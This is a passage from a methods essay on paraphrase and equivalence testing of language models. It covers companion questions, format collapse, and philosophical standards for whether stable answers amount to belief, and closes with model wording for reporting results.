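| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B said yes for most of the statements when asked whether it agreed, and also when asked whether it disagreed. For four of the models, the yes rates for the two questions add up to between 120 and 130 percent. GPT-4o's add up to just under the 100 percent that consistent answers would give, although errors in opposite directions could be canceling out.

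Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, because they said "no" more often than they had picked the second option when asked neutrally. That comparison doesn't work for the "disagree" question, where "no" corresponds to the first option. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option 2,915 times but said "no" to "Do you disagree?" only 1,390 times. The data look more like a lean towards "yes", or towards whichever option comes first, since the prompts listed "Yes" before "No". Telling these two explanations apart would require prompts that list "No" first.

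A model with balanced views on road charges will fail the companion test because it answers yes about half the time to both questions. To distinguish it from a model that answers at random, the researcher can change the facts in the question, such as by raising the fee to 50 euros a day. If the yes rate drops sharply, the answers depend on the content. Content edits can also help set the margin, but here the researcher only needs to see whether the answers change.

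The edit has to be one that should change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank gray image. MedGemma-27B was the least sensitive to paraphrase of the three models in this experiment, changing its answer under at least one paraphrase on 9.4 percent of questions. It gave the same answer with the blank image as with the X-ray 85 percent of the time. MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 18.2 percent of questions and matched its blank-image answer 66 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the larger model is stable partly because it ignores the picture. This is plausible, but a model that uses the picture would also match often if it said no to blank images and correctly said no for the many patients without the condition. A better test would compare answers only for patients who have the condition.

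*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses both checks to score models that rate how well a caption fits an image. The first score is the average change in rating between a caption and its paraphrase. The second is how often the true caption gets a higher rating than a version with the wrong object, color or number. A model that gave every caption the same rating would get a perfect first score but zero on the second.

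Looking inside the model can give further evidence about why its answers are stable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the circuit, or the internal connections that matter most, when a model rates a sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B on one task, the circuits traced under the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9 percent. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 percent, and the overlap expected by chance was under 5 percent. The rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a different set of examples did. This suggests that the same circuit produces the answer under both wordings, but doesn't show what the circuit represents.

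### When only the format changes

An equivalence test can also fail even when the model hasn't changed its answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models 150 requests, each with five rewordings. When the original asked for only a label, the rewordings often produced conversational prose instead, even at temperature 0. A program that looks for an exact match would mark such a reply as wrong even if it contained the right answer.

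But the study doesn't show that the content stayed the same. Only about 22 percent of the replies to these rewordings contained the correct label. Some of the rest may have given the right answer in other words, and some were presumably wrong.

Maiti and Chowdhury's news-sorting experiment is a cleaner case because they looked for the category even in badly formatted replies. The prompt asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON 99 percent of the time under the original prompt and 31 percent under one paraphrase. The categories it chose still stayed largely the same, often with more than 90 percent agreement.

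However, researchers can't assume that changing the format leaves a model's answers unchanged. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares answers in ordinary chat and in structured formats to requests with many good answers, such as "Name a tree". The change of format significantly shifted 53 percent of the answers that a model gave stably in chat. A settled opinion may shift less easily than a choice of tree, but this needs testing.

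Researchers can sort these replies into categories by content, with a separate category for unreadable ones. *PSF-Med* excluded the 3.2 to 8.7 percent of replies that were unusable, including hedges such as "possibly", so a rewording that turns a firm yes into "possibly" does not count as a change. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) handles the problem better by separating failures where a model gives up from those where it reasons its way to a wrong answer. When one kind of confusing variable name made Claude Opus 4 fail problems it had solved before, 63 percent of the failed replies were very short or far shorter than the original solution.

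### What belief requires beyond stable answers

Even if the wordings are equivalent and well chosen, and the answers respond to the content, whether stable answers show that the model has a belief still depends on what counts as a belief.

Consistency under paraphrase was an established measure by 2021. Elazar and colleagues used it to test whether a model's factual knowledge was reliable, and measured it separately from accuracy. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues treated it as one sign of belief among several. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in a pair 69.5 percent of the time on one dataset and 25.8 percent on another. The paper also tested logical consistency. A model that correctly accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should accept that it has a brain, and the models got such implied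 facts right 85.6 percent of the time. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models did so only 16.5 percent of the time.

Hase and colleagues concluded that belief comes in degrees and that these models had it to a limited extent. Current models are far larger and would probably do much better. But the results still show that a model can do well on one sign of belief and badly on another, so doing well on paraphrases doesn't show that a model would do well on the other signs.

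Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's internal states. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about plain facts that the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, reverse when the sentence is negated, and behave sensibly when sentences are combined.
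- Uniformity: the same internal code should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces text, so that altering the state changes the answers.

Stability under rewording is one part of coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that even full coherence is too weak to establish belief. A state that tracks what most Westerners believe would also stay the same when a question is reworded. The companion test doesn't rule out such a state, because if most people favor road charges, most also reject free entry. A model that reported majority opinion would therefore answer both questions correctly without having a view of its own. A researcher would need questions on which the popular answer differs from the one the model's other behavior implies.

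Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in language models from behavior alone, partly because the models do so little besides produce text. That reason has weakened now that many models work as agents. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, rely entirely on behavior. They borrow a standard from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

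Researchers gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a probability, ratings and decisions such as whether to accept a bet. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each case a single number, the degree of belief, and used that number to predict responses not used in the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

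This check is much more demanding than rewording, because the 16 prompts ask for different things that should all follow from one belief. It also shows that a model can fail an equivalence test and still have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as a probability threshold, as a choice with stated costs and as a bet. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet, so their answers depended on the framing, but the answers still varied with the same underlying number.

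Another question is what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written before answering. A model that says yes to road charges 70 percent of the time may reason its way to a firm yes in some conversations and a firm no in others. An equivalence test on the overall rate would pass, but it is unclear whether that rate reflects any single belief.

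### The view that there is nothing to measure

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs at all. If they are right, the argument fails at its fifth premise however stable the answers are. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a version of this view from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text might likewise reward it for tracking the truth.

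The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that models have none. They also set aside the separate worry that a model's words may not be connected to the things they describe.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that language agents, which store plans and observations as text and act on them, can have beliefs. The argument is weaker for a model that only answers survey questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. When a model that takes no actions contradicts itself, it isn't obvious what evidence would show which statement it believes.

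Even Smolin and Wilder, who find the idea of belief useful, accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. That disagreement doesn't affect the first four premises. Someone who thinks models have no beliefs can still use passed equivalence and companion tests to predict how a model will answer.

### What each result allows a researcher to write

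The following sentences assume a 10-point margin declared in advance, and raters who judged the two wordings equivalent.

- **Passed, with no companion test.** "Under these settings, the chance of a yes differed by less than 10 points between the two wordings (estimated shift 2 points, 90 percent interval −1.6 to 5.6)." This says nothing about belief, since a model that always says yes could produce the same verdict.
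- **Passed, with a companion test.** "The model favored road charges under both wordings, and its yes rate fell from 90 to 12 percent when we asked the opposite question." The researcher can call this a stable tendency to answer in favor. To call it a belief, the researcher should name the standard, for example: "Treating the model as believing that cities should charge drivers also predicted its choices in 12 related decisions." That sentence requires having tested the decisions.
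- **Failed, with a shift beyond the margin.** If the yes counts are 360 and 280 out of 400, the 95 percent interval for the shift is about 15 to 25 points. "Rewording the question lowered the yes rate by more than 10 points. Either the answers depend on phrasing, or the wordings differ in a way our raters missed." The researcher can't conclude that the model has no belief.
- **Undecided.** If the counts are 45 and 42 out of 50, the 90 percent interval runs from −5 to 17 points. "We could not rule out a shift of 10 points or more, so these data show neither that the answers are stable nor that they are unstable."

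*When Protection Overrides Consequences* words its result carefully. After paraphrasing the prompts, the researchers "detect no statistically reliable shift" in four models' choices. This wording does not imply that the choices stayed the same, and readers can check the 95 percent intervals reported alongside it against their own margin.
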